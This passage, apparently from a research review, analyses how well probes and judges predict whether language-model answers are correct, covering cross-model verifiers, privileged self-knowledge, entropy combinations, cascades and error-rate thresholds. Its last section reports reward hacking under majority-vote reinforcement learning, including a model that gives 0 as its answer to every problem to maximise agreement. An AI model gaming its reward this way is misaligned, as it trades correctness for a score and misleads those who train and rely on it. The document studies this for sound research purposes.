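For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, with Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.792 to 0.866. Across all eight cases, the average rose from 0.807 to 0.864, with gains between 0.015 and 0.082. With probes trained on the other question set, the average rose from 0.749 to 0.828. For varying errors, the average rose from 0.909 to 0.937 with probes trained on the same question set.

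The table compares four verifiers on repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B, again on SciQ. The model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Much of the gain seems to come from using a larger model. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best combined score gave no weight to the original model's own probe. The small verifiers are better evidence that using a different model helps, because their probes did slightly worse alone but still improved the combined score. Llama-3.2-3B helped more than Qwen2.5-3B, as one would expect if models from different families make different mistakes, but the difference was only 0.01.

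In the main experiment, every verifier was larger than the model it checked. Tan and colleagues didn't compare the method with letting the verifier answer the question itself, a natural alternative for anyone already running the larger model.

The verifier reads each answer once and generates nothing. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a 14-billion-parameter verifier uses about as much computation to read an answer as an 8-billion-parameter model uses to generate 1.75 answers of the same length. For a 70-billion-parameter verifier, the equivalent is 8.75 answers, or nearly as much computation as ten samples, although reading is faster than generating because the model can process all the tokens at once. Both estimates leave out the prompt. At 16-bit precision, the weights take up about 28 GB for the smaller verifier and 140 GB for the larger one. The second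 probe can use the same accuracy labels as the first, but the builder must run every training answer through the verifier.

### Whether different models repeat the same errors

Tan and colleagues proposed the method after finding little overlap between the errors that different models repeat. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

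Other measures of overlap give much higher figures. On a leaderboard with 71 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer in every sample on 100 questions. A second model gets 70 of them right and gives the first model's wrong answer on 18 of the other 30, so the two agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If the second model gives that answer in every sample on ten of the 18, it shares only 10% of the first model's repeated errors. The leaderboard questions were also multiple choice, which makes wrong answers more likely to coincide.

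There is considerable evidence that more capable models share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this even after accounting for whether two models had the same developer or architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They compared each model only with models from other developers and used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

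Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies didn't lower the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

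Wrong reference labels could inflate the correlation between such accurate judges. Suppose two judges each make independent errors 5% of the time and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Both judges will usually appear to fail on the mislabelled items, so their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues report that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels made little difference, but they tested ten open-weight judges with an average accuracy of about 63%. The true correlation between the frontier models may therefore be lower than 0.56.

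*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A cross-model probe could find much less independent evidence in a field like law than Tan and colleagues found on trivia and elementary science.

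A verifier that gives the same wrong answers as the model may still be useful. A probe can detect some repeated errors from the hidden states of the model that makes them, so a probe on the verifier's hidden states may also detect errors that the verifier would make itself. None of these studies of newer models trained a cross-model probe, so it is unknown how much shared errors reduce the gains from such a probe.

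Having to use an open-weight verifier for a closed frontier model may be an advantage, because the two may make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. The correlation is low partly because the judges differ in accuracy. If one judge is wrong 8% of the time and the other 34%, the correlation can't exceed 0.41. But an open-weight verifier may know too little to recognize a frontier model's errors, even if it makes different ones itself.

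The overlap in wrong answers also varies widely between pairs of models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models every question five times and compared all the samples between models. They calculated the share of comparisons with at least one wrong answer in which both models gave the same wrong answer. This share ranged from 2% to 47% in four example pairs on GPQA Diamond.

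Tieman and Markou also tried to predict the overlap in two models' errors without marked answers. They estimated how similar the models' texts were by measuring how much a compression program could shorten them by processing them together. Pairs with less similar texts tended to share fewer errors on all ten question sets, but the average rank correlation was only −0.22. A builder with enough marked answers would do better to train a probe on each candidate verifier and compare their AUROCs on the original model's repeated errors.

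## Whether the head reads the model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A cross-model probe can judge an answer from the hidden states of a model that didn't write it, so an ordinary self-evaluation head may not be measuring its own model's knowledge. Suppose a head gives a low score to the question about Sotorasib. The head may have detected that this particular model has only a weak memory of the drug. Or it may have detected that the question is about mutant proteins, a hard topic for most models, which another program could do from the question's text alone.

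Researchers use "privileged knowledge" to mean information about a model's correctness that is found only in its own activations. If a head uses none of this information, a program without access to the model could replace it. Agreement among samples doesn't raise the same doubt about whether the measure depends on the model, because it is calculated from the model's own answers.

### The outside-reader control

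A simple experiment compares the head with readers that have no access to the model:

1. Let the model under test, called the target, answer a set of questions, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Save the target's hidden states for these questions and train a probe on the marks.
3. Run the same questions through another language model and through a text-embedding model. Train the same kind of probe on their vectors, still using the target's marks.
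4. Compare the AUROCs of all the probes on the same held-out questions.

The outside probes predict whether the target's answer is right, not whether the outside model would answer correctly. If the target's own probe does better than every outside probe, the target's hidden states probably contain information that the outside models' hidden states lack. Beating a probe on a weak outside model is too easy, so at least one outside model should be as large as the target.

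Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training text. Starting from each model, they trained P(IK) heads to predict A's success on trivia questions and B's. In predicting A's success, the heads started from A and from B both had an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's, the head started from B had an AUROC of 0.872 and the head started from A had 0.846.

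They also looked at the questions that only one model got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each head gave higher average scores to the questions its own model got right, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. *Looking Inward* (2024), a study of introspection in language models, calls the results mixed but generally positive. It also proposes testing whether predictions transfer to very different questions, since links between a question's features and the model's success are unlikely to carry over. By that test, the failures of probes on new tasks count against self-knowledge.

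### Shortcuts in the wording of questions

A small outside model can predict fairly well whether a much larger model will answer a question correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, about 1/350 the size of the target, LLaMA-3-8B. A classifier on its embeddings predicted whether LLaMA would answer correctly, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six question sets. The embedding model received only the question and is too small to hold many facts.

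Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts that make this possible. A head can use the question's form as well as its topic. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, LLaMA answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.

Incomplete reference answers create a third shortcut. In ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a head can perform well by learning the flaw and giving low scores to all such questions.

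The table compares the embedding model with a probe on LLaMA's hidden states, before and after a change of topic. The Mintaka figures leave out yes-or-no and numerical questions. Explain is a set of requests for longer explanations.

| Question set | Familiar topics: embedding model | Familiar topics: LLaMA probe | New topics: embedding model | New topics: LLaMA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.576 | 0.703 |
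| Mintaka | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.686 |

On ParaRel, the probe scored 0.888, only 0.06 above the embedding model's 0.826. Testing on new topics removed most of what the embedding model could use, and the probe's lead grew to 0.13. On Explain, however, the lead shrank from 0.15 to 0.07, so removing shortcuts doesn't always leave a larger signal private to the model.

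Seo and colleagues subtract the embedding model's AUROC from the head's and treat the remainder as the model's self-awareness. This measure is rough because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so an embedding model that scores 0.83 leaves a remainder of at most 0.17, while one that scores 0.58 leaves up to 0.42. A larger outside model might also predict more from the question, which would shrink the remainder. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, they appear to have subtracted the baseline for a different question set, which overstates the remainder by about 0.02.

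Another test used a score with much less room for shortcuts. LLaMA was told to answer in one word, and the probabilities of the most likely first tokens were averaged. On familiar ParaRel topics, this score reached only 0.692, far below the probe. On new topics, it reached 0.731, compared with 0.703 for the probe. The score probably transfers better because a single number can't carry much information about the topic.

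### Recall and truth

Even if a head reads something private to the model, that information may not show whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has stored. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training text, and it would retrieve the wrong city in much the same way as the right one.

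To separate such errors from plain guesses, Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong completion, they blocked the model's attention to the subject, such as "Barack Obama", and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error "associated", meaning it depended on something the model had learned about the subject. Of the 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

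They then trained a separate classifier for each kind of error, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Score | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, which involve no language model, came within 0.06 of the probe on errors without a learned association. Models tend to know less about obscure people and places, so someone without access to the model can guess where its recall will fail. On errors with a learned association, page views were useless and the probe was weak. When the training data mixed both kinds of error, performance on errors without a learned association also fell, from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

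The 16% figure understates the problem when users mostly ask about well-known subjects. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of all completions were associated errors and 34% were other errors, so associated errors made up 29% of all errors. Agreement among samples was also poor at detecting them, as it is with errors that a model repeats every time.

However, an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about truth beyond recall. The probe also used only the last layer, which may not be the best one. Whether a model can recall a fact is itself a property of that model. The experiment shows a limit on what a head can detect, not that an outside reader could detect it equally well.

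### One judge for many models

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested the outside-reader idea with whole language models as judges. Each judge was fine-tuned on about 10,000 marked answers to MMLU exam questions, and its probability of replying "yes" was used as the score. In one version, the judge saw only the question and the name of the model being judged, while in the other it also saw that model's full response. The table gives the AUROCs for two large models judging themselves and each other.

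| Target | Judge | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged knowledge of their own correctness. They highlight that, from the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would do as well as either model, and the AUROCs are therefore better evidence than the accuracies.

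Qwen may be the better judge, whoever wrote the answers. Averaging over both targets cancels this out, because each model then judges itself once and the other once. With only the question as input, self-judging averages 0.755 and cross-judging 0.743. The same calculation gives self-judging a lead of 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.013 for the two models of Kadavath and colleagues. These differences are tiny and have no error bars, but all four favor self-judging.

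When the judges were also given the response, the lead reversed, and they did better on each other's responses than on their own. The two large models averaged 0.813 on their own responses and 0.830 on each other's, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B averaged 0.783 on their own and 0.797 on each other's. This would be expected if a model tends to judge its own mistakes to be correct, though two pairs of models are not much evidence.

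If a model's knowledge of itself adds so little, one judge could learn from the answers of many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each training example contained the question, the answer, the name of the model that wrote it and whether it was right. They compared the resulting judge, which they call a generalized correctness model, with eight judges that each learned from a single model's answers.

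On MMLU, the general judge was better for all eight targets, by an average of 2.2 percentage points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a Qwen3-8B judge trained only on its own answers (0.867 compared with 0.835). When the system withheld enough of Llama3-70B's answers to hold the error rate at 5%, coverage was 10.8% higher with the general judge than with the judge trained on Llama alone.

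The judge also worked on models whose answers were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a judge trained on that model's answers. For Qwen3-32B, the two judges had nearly the same AUROC. This could save a builder much of the work of retraining the judge after a model change.

Judges transferred less well to a new question set than to a new model. The general judge trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a judge trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the judge trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the error to 0.031.

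Most of this skill seems to be recognizing right answers rather than knowing each model's habits. When the judge saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the target model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The general judge trained on eight times as many examples as each of the others, so its lead doesn't come only from the variety of models.

### Privileged knowledge where models disagree

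Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, object that tests like these can hide privileged knowledge, because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. If a probe on the second model's states perfectly predicts that model's success, it will also be right about the first model 80 times, even though it uses no information from the first. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) faces a similar problem with behaviour in general, because much of what a model does is common to other models and only the rest can test self-knowledge.

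Ashuach and colleagues describe a hidden state *h* as holding two kinds of information:

$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

The public part contains whatever any model could extract from the question, such as its topic and the names in it. The private part depends on the particular model, for example on whether it has retrieved the fact from memory. The symbol ⊕ means only that the state holds both parts. The experiment tests for an advantage that public information couldn't explain, without separating the two parts directly.

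The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each also served as an outside reader for the other two, alongside an 8-billion-parameter embedding model. The questions came from three factual sets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). Linear probes read the hidden state at the end of the question in every fifth layer.

On the full test sets, a model's own probe had no consistent advantage over probes trained on other models' states. The models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Gemma's own probe had a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so its lead could come from better representations of the questions.

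Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions that either the target or the outside model got right, but not both. They still trained the probes on all the training questions. If they had trained only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a probe trained on the outside model's states could have learned to predict the target's success by reversing its prediction for the outside model, without any information about the target.

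The table gives the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside model's probe, averaged over layers. The results come from a later run that added Qwen3-32B as both a target and an outside reader.

| Target | Factual sets, all questions | Factual sets, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.011 |
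| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 to −0.006 | 0.000 to +0.022 | −0.009 |

On questions where the models disagreed, the three smaller target models' own probes outperformed the outside probes on every factual dataset. All nine leads were statistically significant in the original run, and seven remained significant after Qwen3-32B was added. The models' own probes had no such advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K the outside probes were often better.

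The advantage on factual questions also grew with depth. It was near zero in the early layers and reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which fits the idea that the model retrieves facts in its middle layers. At the best layer, the advantage ranged from 0.030 to 0.081 across the three smaller targets.

### How large the advantage is

Ashuach and colleagues summarize the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread as five AUROC points. It is the share of the distance to a perfect AUROC that the target's own probe closes:

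$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the model's own probe leads the outside probe by 0.034, which closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. The outside probe must therefore have scored about 0.50, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same calculation puts all three smaller models' own probes between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 on factual disagreements, and between 0.53 and 0.59 at the best layer. The private signal seems real, but it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

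The subset also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, a probe that perfectly predicts the second model's success would be wrong on all 20 disagreements. Part of the lead can therefore come from information in the outside model that causes its probe to make wrong predictions. That information must be specific to the outside model, so the result still suggests that models hold private information. But a system that receives all kinds of questions gains only the difference on the full set, which was close to zero for most of the models.

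Another experiment suggests that the factual probes respond mostly to the names and nouns in a question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to these words, ran them through the target model and trained new probes. The new probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' margin above chance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and just over half on Mintaka. On GSM1K they fell to chance, because a word problem's difficulty depends on the calculation rather than on the people or things it mentions.

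### Heads that also read the answer

A self-evaluation head might use information that is unavailable to a probe that reads only the question. After the model answers, its hidden states may also reflect which answer it gave and how strongly it favoured that answer over the alternatives.

This matters most in mathematics, where there may be little private information to find before the model starts on a problem. A head like Gnosis reads the whole chain of reasoning, in which the model may have made a mistake or tried several approaches. The lack of an advantage in mathematics therefore doesn't show that Gnosis only recognizes hard problems.

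But another model can read the answer too. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, seeing the response raised Qwen2.5-72B's AUROC on Llama3-70B's answers by 0.122, but raised Llama3-70B's AUROC on its own answers by only 0.041. Fine-tuning changed the judges' hidden states, however, so these experiments don't directly test a head on a frozen model.

The cross-model probes of Tan and colleagues come closer to testing this, since they read the answer and left the models unchanged. On repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the probe on that model did slightly better than probes on two much smaller models but worse than probes on two much larger ones. Comparing it with a probe on another model of the same size, using answers where the two models disagree, would give a clearer result, but none of these studies did this.

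### Choosing which model's states to read

A head that recognizes hard questions can still be useful to someone who only wants to filter answers, as long as the questions in use resemble those in training, but it may take more resources than necessary. A classifier trained on a small embedding model with the same marks is worth trying before building a head. If the two score about the same on held-out questions, the embedding model is the better choice for screening questions before the target answers. It also works for closed models because it needs no access to hidden states.

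If the target model's own probe is clearly better, including on topics left out of training, it is worth extracting the model's activations and retraining the head when the model changes. The probe is most likely to have this advantage on factual questions.

Choosing between two models of similar ability is much harder than filtering. The choice affects accuracy only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Ashuach and colleagues' probes were close to chance on those questions, so question-only heads will probably add little there.

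A stronger outside model that can read the answer is usually a better judge of it than the target model. In one comparison by Xiao and colleagues, Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, while Gemma3-27B judged them with 83.1%. When the roles were reversed, Gemma3-4B judged Gemma3-27B's answers with 79.4% accuracy, hardly better than the 78.8% from calling every answer right.

Someone who can run a stronger judge on every answer should also consider letting it answer the questions. Qwen2.5-72B was the better judge of Llama3-70B's answers, and it also got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right, compared with Llama's 78.3%. Using it only as a judge makes sense if reading an answer takes much less compute than writing one, or if the system has to use Llama for other reasons.

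The strongest model available has no stronger model to judge it. A head that reads its own activations could be most useful for that model, but the evidence comes from much smaller models. The largest models evaluated were Qwen2.5-72B in the tests that used language models as judges and Qwen3-32B in the tests that used hidden-state probes on disagreements.

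## Combining the two and putting a score to use

A system with no stronger model to judge its answers can still use both a self-evaluation head and sampling. Sampling misses errors that the model repeats every time, and the head is least reliable on unfamiliar questions, so combining them could work better than using either alone.

### Adding a correctness probe to entropy

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested this for systems that abstain unless the estimated risk is low enough. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended questions adapted from medical exams. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters wrote one low-temperature answer to each question, plus ten at a temperature of 1 for computing semantic entropy. A logistic probe, trained on accuracy labels,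 took the hidden state at the end of the question as input. For each model and question set, the study used 700 questions for training, 150 for setting the threshold and 150 for testing.

The combined score is a logistic regression with two inputs, the entropy *H* and the probe's estimated probability *p* that the answer is right:

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1 H + w_2(1-p) + b)}}$$

Suppose the weights are 1.5 and 3 and the offset is −2.5. If two answers both have an entropy of 0, the one with a probe score *p* of 0.9 gets a risk of 0.10, and the one with a *p* of 0.3 gets a risk of 0.40.

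Entropy alone can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both have an entropy of 0, as many did with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, an entropy threshold tuned to a strict target let through many more errors than the target allowed, while the combined score came much closer to its targets.

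The table gives the AUROCs for all twelve combinations of model and question set.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B: TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.2 3B: BioASQ | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.2 3B: MedicalQA | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B: TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3 4B: BioASQ | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
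| Qwen3 4B: MedicalQA | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B: TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Gemma 3 4B: BioASQ | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 3 4B: MedicalQA | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B: TriviaQA | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B: BioASQ | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
| Ministral 8B: MedicalQA | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy. That is true of the entropy scores they tested that need less compute, but semantic entropy from ten samples had a higher AUROC than the combination in seven of the twelve cases. Compared with semantic entropy, the combination had a better risk-coverage curve in seven cases and kept closer to its target error rates in five. With 150 test questions, the standard errors of these AUROCs are about 0.02 to 0.06, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

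The training procedure probably explains part of Ministral's large drop on MedicalQA, from 0.772 to 0.628. Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination on the same 700 questions they used to train the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its own training questions than on new ones, so the regression gives it too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but call it mild. A builder can avoid it by splitting the training questions into five parts, scoring each part with a probe trained on the other four, and fitting the combination on those scores.

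A version that needs less compute replaces the ten samples with a probe trained on entropy labels. Together, this probe and the accuracy-trained probe averaged 0.824 on TriviaQA, almost the same as semantic entropy at 0.826, but they scored lower than semantic entropy on BioASQ (0.732 vs. 0.760) and MedicalQA (0.662 vs. 0.702). The accuracy-trained probe alone averaged 0.801, 0.721 and 0.659 on the three sets, so the entropy-trained probe added little.

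### Sampling only the doubtful answers

A cascade gives every answer a head score and draws samples only when that score is intermediate, which avoids most of the sampling. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took 4.33 seconds.

Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions, 8,000 of them correctly, and the head sorts the answers as follows.

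| Head's score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,500 | 6,240 | 260 | Show the answer |
| Middle | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | Draw ten samples |
| Low | 1,500 | 560 | 940 | Withhold the answer |

Sampling only the middle 20% takes 20,000 extra answers instead of 100,000. Suppose the system shows a middle answer only if at least nine of its ten samples agree with it, and 900 of the 1,200 right answers pass this test. The 800 wrong answers include 240 errors that the model repeats in every sample, so those all pass. Another 60 pass because their samples happen to agree. In total, the system shows 7,700 answers, of which 560 (7.3%) are wrong.

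These 560 errors need different remedies. Sampling missed the 240 repeated errors, but the head had already given them doubtful scores. Keeping the head's score as an input at the second stage, as in the combination above, could catch some of them. The 260 errors with high scores never reached the second stage, where sampling would have caught those whose answers vary between samples. Drawing samples for a random 5% of the high-scoring answers (325 answers) would take 3,250 more generations and give an estimate of how many such errors the head misses. Questions of a kind missing from the head's training data should go straight to sampling.

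Kim and colleagues, whose early-stopping method is described above, ran a cascade like this with token-level confidence in place of a trained head. On GSM8K, the first stage accepted 60.6% of the answers from Gemma-3-27B, and 98.6% of those were right. For the three-billion-parameter Llama model, it accepted 49.0%, of which 91.3% were right, so about 56 wrong answers never reached the second stage. Sampling would have corrected few of them, because applying the second stage to every problem raised the final accuracy only from 83.85% to 84.38%, a difference of seven problems.

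With reasoning models, the first stage can check whether the model had settled on its answer before the chain ended. The method in *Concise-9B* (2026) prompts the model for its answer at the last two checkpoints in the chain, which takes about 48 tokens each time. If both answers match the final one, it accepts the chain. Otherwise it generates a second chain, and a third if the first two disagree. In one test, it accepted the first chain for 82.7% of the problems. It solved 1,979 problems, compared with 1,984 for a method that always starts with two chains, and generated 33% fewer tokens. In a second test with longer chains, it used 43% fewer tokens and solved 10 fewer problems.

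The sampling stage can also use less compute. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, record the model's probabilities for all the possible final answers at the end of each chain, instead of only the answer it gave. On a corrected version of MMLU, this needed 46% to 96% fewer chains than methods that count answers. The method stops once it has identified the model's most common answer with enough confidence, so if that answer is wrong, it settles on the error sooner too.

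### Setting the threshold for a target error rate

Suppose someone wants at most 5% of the displayed answers to be wrong. They grade a random sample of recent answers, including ones with low scores, and count the errors among answers that score above each possible threshold. The table shows an example with 1,000 graded answers.

| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Upper limit on risk |
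|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 30% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 15 | 50% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 650 | 32 | 65% | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| 0.70 | 750 | 60 | 75% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 880 | 114 | 88% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20.0% | 22.2% |

Phillips and colleagues use the loosest threshold whose observed risk meets the target, which here is 0.80. But 32 errors in 650 answers is also a plausible result for a true error rate above 5%. The last column allows for this. For *k* errors among *n* accepted answers, the upper limit *u* is the error rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer:

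$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05$$

A careful user starts at the strictest threshold and moves down the table until the upper limit exceeds the target, then keeps the last threshold that passed. In this example that is 0.90, so the extra safety reduces coverage by 15 points.

Strict targets need many graded answers. Even if none of the accepted answers are wrong, it takes 59 of them to bring the upper limit on the error rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Phillips and colleagues used 150 questions to set the threshold in their experiments, so accepting a fifth of the answers would leave only 30 to judge by. This small sample may explain part of the trouble they found at strict targets.

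Kim and colleagues set their first-stage threshold from 128 labeled examples. They take the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the accepted answers are right, or the average confidence of all the right answers if that is higher. For the small Llama model on MATH500, this accepted only 36 of the 500 test answers, and 86% of those were right, short of the 90% target. They also offer a version without labels, which fits two bell curves to the confidence scores and treats the curve with the higher average confidence as the right answers. If a model is confidently wrong about a whole topic, this version counts those errors as right answers too.

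In a cascade, the graded examples have to go through both stages. In the example with 10,000 questions, 4% of the high-scoring answers were wrong, which meets a 5% target, but 7.3% of all the answers the system showed were wrong.

### Recalibrating and checking for drift

A threshold set this way works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Recalibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability. For example, if a wrong answer costs $20 and having a person check an answer costs $1, the system should show an answer only when its probability of being wrong is below 5%. A simple correction fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to a few hundred graded answers:

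$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b)}}$$

If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is −0.3, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.73. Fitting the correction on half the graded answers and testing it on the other half shows whether it helps.

Updating the model can make the head's score and the chosen threshold unreliable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared a model's hidden states for the same question and answer at different points in training and found them significantly different. The head may still work after a small update, but the builder needs to check. The most direct way is to keep several hundred questions with reference answers, have the updated model answer them, grade the new answers, and recompute the AUROC and the error rate above the threshold.

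Between updates, the share of answers in each band can reveal a change without any grading. If the middle band normally holds 20% of the answers but holds 27% of 2,000 answers one week, the increase is nearly eight times the standard error, so either the questions or the model has changed. A steady share is only weak evidence that the head still works, because the head can give the same mix of scores while ranking the answers badly.

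For that reason someone should also grade a random sample of the displayed answers. If the true error rate is 5%, a monthly sample of 200 answers would contain 16 or more errors less than 5% of the time. If the rate had doubled to 10%, it would contain that many about 86% of the time.

### When agreement becomes the reward

So far we have used the confidence score only to judge the model. It can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Training will then favour whatever raises the score, including changes that don't make the model right more often.

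The usual reward of this kind is a majority vote. The model answers a problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns the reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), training on this reward at first matched or beat training on true answers on three benchmarks. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems fell. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a milder version of this problem with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster than it did with true labels, and accuracy stopped improving once agreement reached its limit.

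*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case of a model learning to give consistent answers instead of correct ones. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It gave the same final answer to an unrelated problem about a wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it earned the full reward. Self-consistency is also useless for judging such a model's answers, because it is 1 on every question.

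*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of collapse. A change that pushes every answer the same way, such as a preference for 0, earns reward on all the problems at once, whereas learning to solve one problem earns reward only on that problem. This explanation fits a finding the paper cites, that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

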